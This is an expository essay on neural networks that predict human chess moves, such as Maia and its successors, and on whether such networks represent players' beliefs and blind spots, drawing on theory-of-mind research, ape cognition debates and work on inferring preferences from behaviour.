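# Predicting Human Moves and Representing Human Minds in Game-Playing Networks

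## Predicting a player's move and representing the player's mind

A human-move predictor is a neural network that takes a game position and outputs the probability that a person will play each possible move. Researchers have built such networks mainly for chess, because websites store records of billions of games between people of every strength. Mental-state attribution goes further by representing what a player believes, plans or has overlooked, and treating these as causes of the player's moves. Psychologists call this theory of mind and have studied it in children and apes for decades. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) extended this research to neural networks. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a network to predict how other artificial agents behave and tested whether its predictions accounted for the agents' false beliefs.

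### One position, two kinds of model

Suppose that White, a fairly weak player, has a queen on b2, a knight on b1, rooks on d1 and h1, and a pawn on h4. White has spent several moves preparing to push that pawn at the black king on g8, on the far side of the board from the queen. Black has a bishop on g7 and has just moved a knight from f6 to d7. This clears the diagonal from g7 to b2, though it looks like a retreat, and the bishop now attacks the undefended queen. If the queen takes the bishop, the black king will take the queen. White should move the queen to safety or block the diagonal with the knight, but many players at this level will push the pawn instead.

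A human-move predictor outputs a list of legal moves with the probability that the player will choose each one. An invented but realistic list might give pawn to h5 34%, queen to c1 21%, and knight to c3 14%, with the remaining 31% spread over the other legal moves.

A model that attributes mental states would also represent that White has not seen the bishop's diagonal, is planning an attack on the other wing, and would like to keep the queen. The unseen diagonal is a blind spot, meaning something true of the game that a player has not noticed, and the model would derive the move probabilities from it. The pawn push is very unlikely, say 2%, if White has noticed the threat, but it is the natural next step, say 55%, if White has not. A model that assigns a 40% chance to White having noticed gives the pawn push a probability of 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.338, which matches the 34% in the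 bare list.

The two models therefore make the same prediction about the next move, but they would differ if a spectator muttered "careful with that bishop". The model with a variable for the blind spot could update that variable, which would change its move probabilities, whereas the remark could not change any entry in the list.

### How a network comes to predict human moves

A policy is a function from positions to move probabilities. In a neural network, the policy depends on millions of numbers called weights, and training means adjusting them.

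In self-play training, a network plays against itself and the training procedure shifts its policy towards moves that win. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, learned this way, as did its open-source counterpart Leela. Such a policy would presumably put nearly all its probability on saving a threatened queen. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) kept AlphaZero's design but replaced the self-play games with games between people. The resulting networks, called Maia, were trained to predict the move a human would play rather than to find the best move.

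The training signal is simple. For each recorded position the network outputs its probabilities, the record supplies the move the person actually played, and the network incurs a loss of −log p(move played). Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, use this loss, known as cross-entropy, for Maia's successor. If the network gave the pawn push 34% and White pushes the pawn, the loss is 1.08 (in natural logarithms). Had the network given it 5%, the loss would be 3.00. Now take all the positions that the network cannot tell apart, and suppose that people choose move *a* in a fraction q(*a*) of them. The average loss is

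−Σ q(*a*) log p(*a*),

and it reaches its minimum when p(*a*) = q(*a*) for every move. What training aims at, in other words, is a table of how often people do what. No term in the formula refers to what anyone saw or wanted.

That does not settle what the trained network computes to produce the table. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) describes Maia as a system that does not explicitly model the cognitive processes behind human decisions. The word "explicitly" matters because training can produce internal variables that nobody designed. Nobody built a variable for blind spots into Maia, but a network might learn to estimate what players overlook if doing so helps it match the frequencies.

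A rating is a number that summarises a chess player's strength from past results. It rises after a win, especially one against a much stronger opponent, and falls after a loss. Elo is the best-known rating system. Tang and colleagues equate a gap of 200 points with a win rate of about 75% for the stronger player. On Lichess, the site that supplied the games for Maia, the mean rating in 2020 was 1525.

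A blunder is a move that sharply lowers the player's chance of winning. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set the threshold at a drop of 10 percentage points. The chance is calculated from a chess engine's score for the position, measured in hundredths of a pawn. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) converts a score *c* into a winning chance with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*)). A level position gives 50%. Players conventionally value a queen at nine pawns, so losing one for nothing lowers *c* to about −900 and the winning chance to about 3.5%. Pushing the pawn therefore lowers White's winning chance by about 46 percentage points.

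### Looking inside the network

A network turns a board position into move probabilities by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, called its internal activations. Maia-2, for instance, summarises a position in 1,024 numbers after each of the two blocks that combine the board with the players' ratings. These numbers are unlabelled, and researchers have two main ways of finding out what they encode.

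A probe is a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. The researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, stores the activations, labels each position with the answer to a question, and trains the classifier to predict that answer. If it succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information. Jiao and colleagues trained probes on Maia-2's activations for 172 yes-or-no questions. The one that exactly fits the queen position is whether this side has a legal move that captures the other side's queen.

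The answer to that question follows from the board and the rules of chess, so a successful probe would show only that the network represents the threat to White's queen, not whether White has noticed it. Probing for the blind spot would require labels that record what White noticed, which game databases don't include.

A probe also does not show whether the rest of the network uses the information. To test that, researchers need an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations or weights and compare the outputs. For example, they can amplify whatever encodes "the queen can be captured" and check whether probability shifts from the pawn push to the queen moves. If it does, the encoding influences the prediction.

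### Two senses of "belief"

Confusing two uses of the word "belief" exaggerates how well a network represents other players' minds. In a game with hidden information, a network may compute a probability distribution over facts it cannot observe, such as the cards in an opponent's hand. This distribution is the network's own belief about the game. An ascribed belief is the network's representation of what another player takes to be true. A poker program that gives its opponent a 30% chance of holding an ace has a belief of the first kind. To represent an ascribed belief, it would need a separate variable for what the opponent thinks the program is holding.

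In an experiment by Rabinowitz and colleagues, agents moved around a grid but saw only a small window of it. Each agent had an extra output that gave its probabilities for where every object was. Objects sometimes swapped places, and when this happened out of an agent's sight, its probabilities still favored the old locations. A second network, the observer, received the entire grid as input, including any swaps, and learned to predict the agents' probabilities. It predicted that they would change after a swap in plain view but not after an unseen one, although its predictions made the edge of an agent's vision less sharp than it really was. After an unseen swap, the observer's input therefore placed an object on one square while the belief it ascribed to the agent placed it on another.

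The observer could learn this because it was trained on the agents' reports, but people playing chess online make no such reports. Chess players can also see the whole board, and White has failed to notice a visible bishop. Even so, the two senses remain distinct in chess. "The bishop can take the queen" is information about the game, while "White thinks the queen is safe" is a belief ascribed to White. A network must represent both at once to attribute the blind spot to White.

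### Association and cause

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives an example of two ways to predict the same action. Harold likes a Lebanese food truck that he saw in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace correctly predicts that he will walk north for lunch. She might reason that he wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is in the north lot, so he will go there. Or she might rely on the regularity that when Harold wants Lebanese food, he goes where he last saw the truck.

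Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, have names for these two routes. Associative theory of mind maps cues about a person's mental state to behaviour. Causal theory of mind represents mental states as causes of behaviour. (They add a third term, planning theory of mind, for using the causal kind in an interaction to work out how to change someone's mind.)

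The difference between the routes matters when Grace wants to get Harold to the south lot. Suppose he uses the building's south door only on days when the truck is on that side. The door then predicts his destination very well, but urging him to use it is useless. He goes out by the south door and turns north because his beliefs haven't changed. Getting him to look out of the south window works, since he can see the truck from there. In the notation of causal inference, P(south lot | south door) is high while P(south lot | do(south door)) is low, where "do" marks a variable that someone has set from outside. An associative model contains only probabilities of the first kind.

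Wu, Schulz and Saxe test this idea in *How to Change a Mind*. If people's theory of mind is causal, they should be able to plan interventions on other people's beliefs and desires, and they should understand that an action requires both the relevant belief and the relevant desire. For example, they should understand that telling Harold where the truck is will have no effect on a day when he wants soup.

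Ho and colleagues expect people to get through much of social life on learned regularities and habits, so with enough experience the difference between predicting behaviour and modelling its causes may often not matter. Grace may know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty lot, but she cannot know from experience how he would react to finding a gorilla there. The practical case for a causal model depends on situations that past behaviour does not cover, and anyone who tries to change another person's behaviour in a new way creates such a situation.

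### Four grades of player model

These distinctions give a scale for what a network might hold about a player.

| Grade | What the model holds in the queen position | Observation that would count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare distribution over moves | Pawn to h5, 34%; queen to c1, 21%; and so on | Accurate probabilities on games outside the training data |
| 2. Trait variables | White's rating is near 1100 and White likes to attack | A probe recovers a lasting feature of the player, and changing it shifts predictions across many positions |
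| 3. Player-state variables | White has not seen the bishop's diagonal | An internal variable tracks what this player has noticed, separately from the board and the rating |
| 4. Player-state variables used as causes | White will push the pawn because White has not seen the diagonal | Predictions stay correct when something new changes what the player believes |

Human-like mistakes are evidence only that a network has learned the distribution of human moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia's moves with a list of documented human biases and found most of those it examined, including a marked preference for captures and checks, but not the expected reluctance to move backwards. The game records already contain such biases as frequencies, so a network that matches those frequencies will reproduce the biases whether or not it represents anything else.

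Trait variables last longer than player-state variables. Rabinowitz and colleagues built this difference into their observer, with one component that summarised an agent's character from its past episodes and another that summarised its state of mind from the current episode so far. Networks can also represent traits without being designed to. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) recovered a partner's working speed from the activations of a network that had learned a cooking game. Finding a trait inside a network is unsurprising when the trait is one of the inputs, as rating is in Maia-2.

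Demonstrating a player-state variable requires much more. Of two players with the same rating in the queen position, one might spot the bishop and the other miss it. A network like Maia-2, which receives only the current board and the two players' ratings, would compute identical activations for both. At most, it could estimate how likely such a player is to have missed the diagonal. That estimate might still count as a crude player-state variable, but only if it tracked whether the player noticed the bishop, and not merely the threat on the board or the popularity of the pawn push. To demonstrate a variable for a particular player, researchers need inputs that differ between the two people and independent evidence of what each of them saw.

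Intervening on a network gives good initial evidence that it uses a player-state variable as a cause of the move, but doesn't prove it. Suppose a researcher finds the variable for "has not seen the diagonal" and flips it, and the network then predicts queen moves instead of the pawn push. This shows that the variable influences the network's output, but a variable that merely correlates with the player's state could do the same. A model of Harold that relied on the south door, for example, would change its prediction whenever someone edited its representation of the door. Changing the player gives stronger evidence. A researcher could warn White about the bishop in a way that no training game contained, give the model the warning as an input, and check whether it predicts the move White then makes.

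Some models belong to the causal grade because their designers made the predicted moves depend on the represented beliefs and desires. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes one such model, written by hand. The model specifies how a rational agent's beliefs and desires lead it to move through space, then uses Bayes' rule, P(beliefs, desires | movements) ∝ P(movements | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires), to infer the mental states from the path. Changing a belief in the model therefore changes the predicted path. A network trained on game records might not have this dependence.

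## What records of moves can settle about a player's mind

Because game databases do not record what players thought, a theory about a player's thoughts can meet the data only through the moves it predicts. The connection is a standard identity of probability theory:

P(move | history) = Σ P(move | *m*, history) · P(*m* | history)

The sum is over every mental state *m* the player might be in, such as having seen the bishop or missed it, and the history is everything that has happened in the game so far. A human-move predictor outputs the left-hand side, which researchers can check against the records. The right-hand side contains the probability of each mental state and how a player in that state moves, neither of which is recorded in the databases.

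Many different right-hand sides give the same total. The 34% for the pawn push assumed a 40% chance that White had noticed the threat and a 55% chance of the push if White had not. If those figures were 20% and 41.75%, and the 2% for players who have noticed stayed the same, the total would still be 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4175 = 0.338. *m* also doesn't have to concern the bishop. It could separate players who think the attack is worth a queen from players who don't. It could even have a single value, in which case the sum reduces to the bare list of moves.

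### Three models of an attacked queen

Suppose 30% of players in the queen position leave the queen attacked. Under model A, a player's attention lapses on 30% of moves, independently each time. Under model B, 30% of players have not seen the diagonal and continue to miss it, while the other 70% have seen it and always save the queen. Both models predict a 30% chance of an error on the next move, so records of one move per game cannot distinguish them, however many games there are.

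Two moves can distinguish A from B if Black does not capture the queen in between. Under A, both moves are errors in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of games. Under B, both are errors in 30% of games, because everyone who missed the diagonal the first time misses it again. If ten players who erred once get a second chance, the probability under A that all ten err again is about six in a million.

In real records, errors would cluster simply because some players are more careful than others. If half of all players lapse on 50% of moves and the other half on 10%, the average is still 30%, but players err on both moves in 13% of games without anyone having a lasting blind spot. Black's failure to capture is also evidence that the threat is hard to spot. A repeat rate above 9% therefore shows that something persists, but it might be a trait of the player or a feature of the position. The same players' other games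 would help distinguish carelessness from a blind spot confined to this bishop, because a careless player leaves other pieces hanging too.

Under Model C, 30% of players leave the queen attacked at the first opportunity, and those who do will do so again. The model includes nothing about what players see, but it gives every possible sequence of moves the same probability as Model B does. More games of the same kind, however many, would therefore not favour either model over the other.

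Separating B from C requires an intervention that the records do not contain, such as pointing out the diagonal to a player who has just ignored it.

| Model | First move leaves the queen attacked | Both moves do | A player who erred once errs again after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: independent lapses | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| B: lasting blind spot | 30% | 30% | About 0% |
| C: bare rule | 30% | 30% | 100% |

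A defender of C could add the clause "unless somebody has warned the player", and the amended rule would match B again, but the defender would need to know about the effect of warnings before writing the clause. B also needs an extra assumption, that a remark about a diagonal makes people look at it. But that assumption is part of what everyone knows about seeing, and it also covers an arrow drawn on the screen or an opponent who stares at the bishop, while C needs a new clause for each.

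### Behaviour-reading and mind-reading

Researchers who study apes have argued for decades over the equivalent of B and C. A chimpanzee that has often watched others purse their lips and bristle their hair can form a general category of threat display and expect a charge to follow. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, call this behavioural abstraction and think chimpanzees probably do it. They ask whether chimpanzees also represent what others see, want or know.

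The evidence in dispute came largely from contests over food. Hare, Call and Tomasello placed a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room, hid food between them and gave the subordinate a head start. Subordinates approached the food more often when the dominant had not watched the hiding. Povinelli and Vonk point out that this behavior could come from reasoning about what the dominant knows or, equally well, from a rule of staying away from food that the dominant was facing when it was put there. The experimenters then replaced the dominant who had watched with one who had not. The rule can also explain the behavior in that control, since a subordinate can apply it to each dominant separately.

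The same difficulty arises in research on whether apes understand what others see. An ape can infer what another ape sees only from observable cues, such as the direction of its head, so any ape that makes the inference must also track the cue. Povinelli and Vonk ask what the inference about seeing would then explain about the ape's behaviour that tracking the cue does not. Better controls only introduce more cues, and they expected that "control will chase control with no end in sight". They proposed instead to give the animal an experience that it must project onto others, an idea that Heyes had sketched with two kinds of goggles.

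This objection is known as the logical problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) traces the argument that followed. Penn and Povinelli accepted in 2007 that tracking another animal's line of gaze across all the experimental conditions takes sophisticated cognition, but they insisted that the variables were behavioural, not mental. Robert Lurz, a philosopher on the sceptical side, argued that animals track such combinations of cues as part of ordinary perception. Cameron Buckner replied that the necessary computations would be as demanding as theory of mind. Lurz also recommended experiments with mirrors to get around the problem and collaborated on some that reported positive results, but these did not persuade the most committed sceptics.

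Part of the disagreement is about how much the term "theory of mind" covers. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Call and Tomasello, who answered "a definite yes" to whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind in the broad sense, but thought the answer might be no if the term requires an understanding of false beliefs.

When Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the philosophers Dennett, Bennett and Harman each pointed out that an animal can predict another's behaviour from its own knowledge whenever the two know the same things. Only a case in which what they know differs tests whether the animal attributes beliefs to the other. A blind spot in chess is such a case, because White does not see a threat that is on the board. Still, a false-belief test does not rule out prediction from a bare rule. As Moore and colleagues observe,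 participants can predict where someone will search for a displaced object from the rule that people look where they last saw things, which is like the rule Grace could use for Harold. Predicting this way is a version of model C.

Andrew Whiten proposed comparing the two accounts by how many connections each requires. For example, there might be four signs that a player has missed the diagonal: a quick move, a queen left where it was, a mouse pointer that never went near the bishop, and preparations on the other wing. There might also be four consequences: another pawn push, surprise when the bishop captures, a long pause after a warning, and an attempt to take the move back. An observer who learned the connection between each sign and each consequence separately would need 4 × 4 = 16 connections. An observer with one intermediate variable, which each sign raises and which makes each consequence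 more likely, would need only 4 + 4 = 8, and a newly discovered sign would immediately bear on all four consequences. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, describe Whiten's proposal as the closest to being acceptable to both camps.

Whiten's criterion does not quite end the dispute. Povinelli and Vonk already agree that chimpanzees have intervening variables, but they ask whether these represent anything more than categories of behaviour. A variable that connected all eight items in the chess example could still be labelled "about to lose a queen" instead of "has not seen the bishop". The label matters less as the number of connections grows, however, and a variable that responds correctly to new signs and warnings has most of the properties anyone wants from a representation of a blind spot. Whiten's criterion is therefore more useful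 for studying networks than the demand for proof that a variable is truly mental. It is also stricter than it looks, because a database of moves alone contains very few of the signs and consequences needed to fill in the diagram.

### What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves open

Adding a condition with a warning separates B from C. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a table of what White would do in every possible situation, including those with warnings, does not determine what White wants.

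A person can be modelled with two components. A reward function *R* represents the person's goals by giving a value to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy π, a choice of action for every situation, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

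To prove this, let *p* be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π for the chosen *R* and for any other reward function. White's games are therefore compatible with White wanting to win, wanting to lose, or having no preference.

Ambiguities of this kind are common in machine learning, and researchers usually remove them by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity fails here. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and consider three absurd explanations of a policy:

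- White has no goals and simply has the habit of making these moves.
- White's only goal is to make exactly these moves, and White pursues it perfectly.
- White's only goal is to avoid these moves, and White always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

A program for any of these absurd explanations needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines. A program for a sensible explanation must also be able to generate the policy, since applying its planner to its reward function produces it. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation compatible with the policy. Adding two minus signs to any sensible explanation also gives its mirror image, (−*p*, −*R*), in which White wants to lose and is as bad at losing as the original White is good at winning.

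The last step, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that a sensible explanation has to specify how biased the person is in every situation, that people and cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting goals from behaviour. Critics have replied that these points show only that the sensible explanation is long, not that the absurd ones are shorter. The shortest program for White's moves might include White's goals and oversights, because something like them presumably produced the moves, and a search for short programs would then find the sensible explanation first. Critics also say that the same argument would wrongly imply that physicists need more than a preference for simplicity, since one could equally well split the history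 of the universe into empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event.

The comparison with physics is weaker than it seems. Physicists mostly want to predict what happens under various conditions, and the equivalent in chess is the policy, which the theorem takes as known. The point about short programs is a good one, but it doesn't settle how the absurd explanations rank. It is less effective against the mirror-image explanation, in which the player wants to lose, because that explanation is at most a few symbols longer than the sensible one. Such a small difference in length is weak grounds for deciding whether a player wants to win.

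An assumption about people can rule out the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Humans evidently share many of these, since they often agree about what others want. In chess, it is enough to assume that players want to win, as nearly everyone in a rated game does. With *R* fixed this way, a chess engine can measure how far each move falls short of the best one. The usual definition of a blunder depends on this step.

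Measuring the shortfall does not explain it, though. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, concludes more broadly that behaviour alone does not separate preferences, beliefs and biases, and that any quantity that is simple to extract from a policy will typically mix the three. White may push the pawn because of a false belief that the queen is safe, a preference for attacking over keeping the queen, or a habit of playing the planned move without checking. If Armstrong is right, a variable learned from moves alone that resembles "has missed the threat" may well be a blend of all three. He leaves open how much help an algorithm would need to separate them. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of beliefs and biases would let the algorithm interpret everything that people have written about their own minds. In his pessimistic one, it would treat that writing as just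 more behaviour to predict.

Looking inside a player may reveal a motive that its moves leave open. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each case. The program for the Alice who wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The program for the Alice who is attracted to Bob estimates the chance from his confident manner and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart, as long as the variables mean what their names suggest.

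Neither human brains nor neural networks have named variables. The code in the example is also Alice's own, whereas a network that had learned to predict Alice from her calls would be a separate system. Finding a variable for love in that network would not show that Alice has one.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Some philosophers would deny that anything is left to find once the predictions are good enough. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as its maker intended, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will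 act on them.

Dennett gives the example of predicting that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that doing so would lose its rook. Hardly anyone could make that prediction from the computer's circuits. We predict human players' moves in the same way. Perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are reasonable, and the opponent will probably choose one of those. Dennett holds that all there is to having a belief is that it appears in the most predictive interpretation of the person's behaviour. His rule of attributing the desires an agent ought to have is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann require, and it rules out the interpretation in which White wants to lose.

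A lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is, but Dennett argues that attributing this desire to it adds nothing, because everyone already knew that it would not move. This is his answer to the worry that such a test is too easy to pass. Saying that White wanted to push the pawn also adds nothing if we say it only after watching White push it.

The main objection is that predictive success depends on the observer and leaves open what goes on inside the thing observed. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so from their point of view humans would apparently not be believers. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They could calculate the exact finger movements a broker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they would fail to see that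 countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

A network that predicts human moves could be in the Martians' position, giving excellent probabilities without containing anything that groups together the different ways White could learn about the bishop. So even on Dennett's view, accurate prediction shows that the player has beliefs an observer could attribute, but not that the network attributes them. To find out whether it does, one would have to check if a spectator's remark, an arrow on the screen and a second look at the diagonal all change its predictions in the same way.

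Blunders pose another problem for the intentional stance. Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs is that people come to know the relevant facts they are exposed to. As he remarks, nobody readily accepts "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from someone who watched the loading. White has been looking at the bishop, so by this rule White knows about the threat and will save the queen. Dennett allows an interpreter to assume less than full rationality, but he sets aside the question of how to interpret limited powers of inference. To predict blunders, an interpreter needs to know which threats people tend to overlook. The interpreter can learn this from records of human games, but not from the assumption that players are rational.

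### When a perfect predictor needs a hidden variable

Records of moves can show that a predictor needs to track a variable, but not whether that variable is mental. An ideal predictor, which always gives the best possible probabilities, must track something beyond the current position if it persists from one move to the next, affects later moves and cannot be read off the board. Under model A nothing persists, so the board is enough. A player's irritation with a noisy neighbour persists, but the predictor can ignore it if it never changes a move. The predictor also doesn't need to remember that White has castled if the position of the king and rook already shows it.

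A lasting blind spot meets all three conditions. Two games can reach the same position by different routes. In one, the bishop has just attacked the queen, while in the other, White has already ignored the attack once. Suppose that 90% of the games with this position are of the first kind and 10% are of the second. Under model B, the chance that White leaves the queen attacked is 30% in the first kind and 100% in the second. A predictor that receives only the board has to give the average, 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 37%, every time. Its average loss, counting only whether the queen stays attacked, is 0.66, against 0.55 for a predictor that also receives the history. Training therefore rewards a network for tracking whether White has already ignored the attack only if it uses whole games rather than single positions.

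Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, give the general argument in an appendix on poker, the game in which they also probed a network for what it had learned about the cards. Let *s* be the complete state of the game, including whatever the predictor cannot observe. The belief state *b*(*s*) is the probability of each possible *s* given the history. For any future event *F*,

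P(*F* | history) = Σ *b*(*s*) · *v*(*s*),

where *v*(*s*) is the chance of *F* starting from state *s*. The derivation splits the probability of *F* according to the state and then drops the history from each term. Dropping it is legitimate only if the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, which is known as the Markov condition. It follows that the belief state is sufficient: a predictor that has it can discard the history without losing any accuracy.

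They illustrate the idea with two biased coins, one of which somebody is tossing out of sight. Suppose the first lands heads 80% of the time and the second 40%. Each head doubles the odds that the first coin is being tossed, and each tail divides them by three. If the odds start even, two heads and a tail bring them to 4 to 3, and the chance of heads on the next toss is 4/7 × 0.8 + 3/7 × 0.4, or about 63%. This prediction requires only the current odds, not the full sequence of tosses. In the queen position, a pawn push is evidence in the same way as a toss. It is 27.5 times as likely from a player who has missed the diagonal (55%) as from one who has noticed it (2%), so it raises the probability of a blind spot from 60% to about 98%.

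In poker, *s* must include the other players' cards and anything else that drives the betting. One example is an opponent's opinion of the network's hand, which persists from one round to the next, affects later bets and is not visible on the table. The argument therefore covers the beliefs that the network ascribes to its opponents as well as its own beliefs about the cards, provided that the opponents have such opinions and act on them. The simulated players that produced the training hands for Kamel and colleagues did not adapt to one another. They chose their actions using estimates of their own chances of winning and randomly assigned styles, so the hidden variables that mattered were cards and styles.

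Kamel and colleagues also write that a predictor must carry information at least as strong as the full belief state, which is more than the argument shows. An ideal predictor can merge any states that lead to the same future moves. If a player who has missed the bishop and a player who has seen it but considers the queen expendable would make the same moves in every game on record, distinguishing them would not improve the predictions of a model trained on those games. Real networks may also fall short of the ideal, especially when a variable improves predictions only in rare positions.

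The argument also does not determine the form in which a predictor holds the information. The same appendix describes predictive state representations, which summarise the history without mentioning hidden states. They consist of the probabilities of a few future observations, called core tests, from which one can calculate the probability of any other. In the queen example, the only test needed is whether White will leave the queen attacked on the next move. Under model B, the probability of this starts at 30% and jumps to 100% once White has ignored the threat. The probability that White has not seen the diagonal is the same before and after. An ideal predictor has to carry this number, but the moves do not determine whether it describes what White has seen or what White will do next.

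## How well networks predict human moves, with and without mental variables

Researchers usually score a human-move predictor by its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the person played the move it rated most likely. No predictor can reach 100%, because people in the same position play different moves. In the queen position, the most popular move is the pawn push, which 34% of players choose. A predictor that receives only the board and the ratings does best by always naming the pawn push, and it will be right 34% of the time. The highest possible score for a given set of inputs is therefore the average popularity of the most popular move. Nobody knows that average for chess, but successive networks have raised the lower bound on it.

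### From Maia to Maia-3

Engines that play to win provide a baseline. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, chose the human move in 33–41% of positions, and versions of Leela in at most 46%. The strongest versions of Stockfish best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, so weakening the engine did not make its play more human.

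They then trained nine Maia networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. The tests left out the first ten half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), which people often play from memory, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Each network was most accurate on players near its own band, and the highest accuracy was 52.9%. Giving Maia the previous 12 half-moves added about 3 percentage points, and leaving out tree search, in which an engine looks ahead through possible continuations, added another 5 to 10.

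McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player is about to blunder. Given only the board, it was right 67.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves. Adding information such as the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's score for the position raised this to 71.7%. The network did far better than Maia on the same task. But its training labels record only whether a move was a blunder, so a player who overlooked a threat gets the same label as one who saw it and misjudged it.

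Nine separate networks can make erratic predictions for neighbouring rating levels, for example that players avoid a mistake at 1300, make it at 1400 and avoid it again at 1500. Tang and colleagues therefore built Maia-2 as a single network with 23.3 million weights and trained it on 169 million games. It first processes the board and the players' ratings separately. Convolutional layers, which combine information from nearby squares, turn the board into a set of 8 × 8 maps called channels, each of which can come to mark a different pattern. A lookup table turns each player's rating band into a list of numbers.

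Attention layers then combine the two. An attention layer computes a query and a key for every channel, compares each query with all the keys, and mixes in more content from the channels whose keys match best. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

Q* = Q + (e₁ ⊕ e₂)W

Here Q contains the queries computed from the board, e₁ and e₂ are the lists of numbers for the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins the lists end to end, and W is a matrix of learned weights. So the ratings influence which board patterns count most towards the prediction.

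Maia-2 correctly predicted 53.25% of human moves on the original Maia test positions, averaged over three groups of players, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia network. Its predictions also vary more smoothly with skill. In 27% of positions, the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia networks. Varying the rating of the player to move changed Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while varying the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%.

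Maia-2 achieved this with less information than Maia. Tang and colleagues dropped earlier positions from the input because they considered the effects of history "anecdotally small" and because a network without them trains faster and can handle puzzles that have no history. As a result, Maia-2 cannot take into account what a player noticed or missed earlier, such as a threat that White has already ignored once.

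Two later systems again use the game's history as input. Allie, described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), works like a language model, taking the whole sequence of moves and predicting the next one. It also predicts how long the player will think and who will win. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*, represents each of the 64 squares separately and takes the current position and the previous seven as input.

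Monroe and colleagues compared these systems on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has about three to eight minutes. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves, the best figure so far for players of all levels. Allie, which has more than four times as many weights as Maia-3, matched 55.7%, or 55.9% with search. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, matched 53.7%, more than Maia-2 (52.0%) and the original Maia (51.6%). Maia-2's score may be low partly because Tang and colleagues had concentrated on slower games.

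### What history and the clock add

The best networks in this comparison receive history, but they also differ from the others in size, design and training data. To isolate the effect of history, Monroe and colleagues trained small versions of Maia-3 that differed only in the number of earlier positions they received. Accuracy was 54.0% with no earlier positions and 55.4% with either seven or 31. History therefore added about 1.4 percentage points, roughly half of what it had added for Maia. The gain shrank steadily as players' ratings rose.

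A lasting blind spot would produce a gain like this, but so would a plan in progress, or moves showing that a player is stronger than their rating. Going beyond seven positions brought no further gain, which is slight evidence against lasting traits, since a longer record ought to make a trait clearer. But the network may just have been too small to use the longer record.

*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The Otter network has 15.3 million weights, and its inputs include the last 20 moves and the clock. A version that received only the board and the ratings scored 47.61%. Adding the moves raised the score to 52.85%, and adding the clock as well raised it to 55.23%. Tarun Kumar S concludes that ignoring history is the main limitation of earlier networks.

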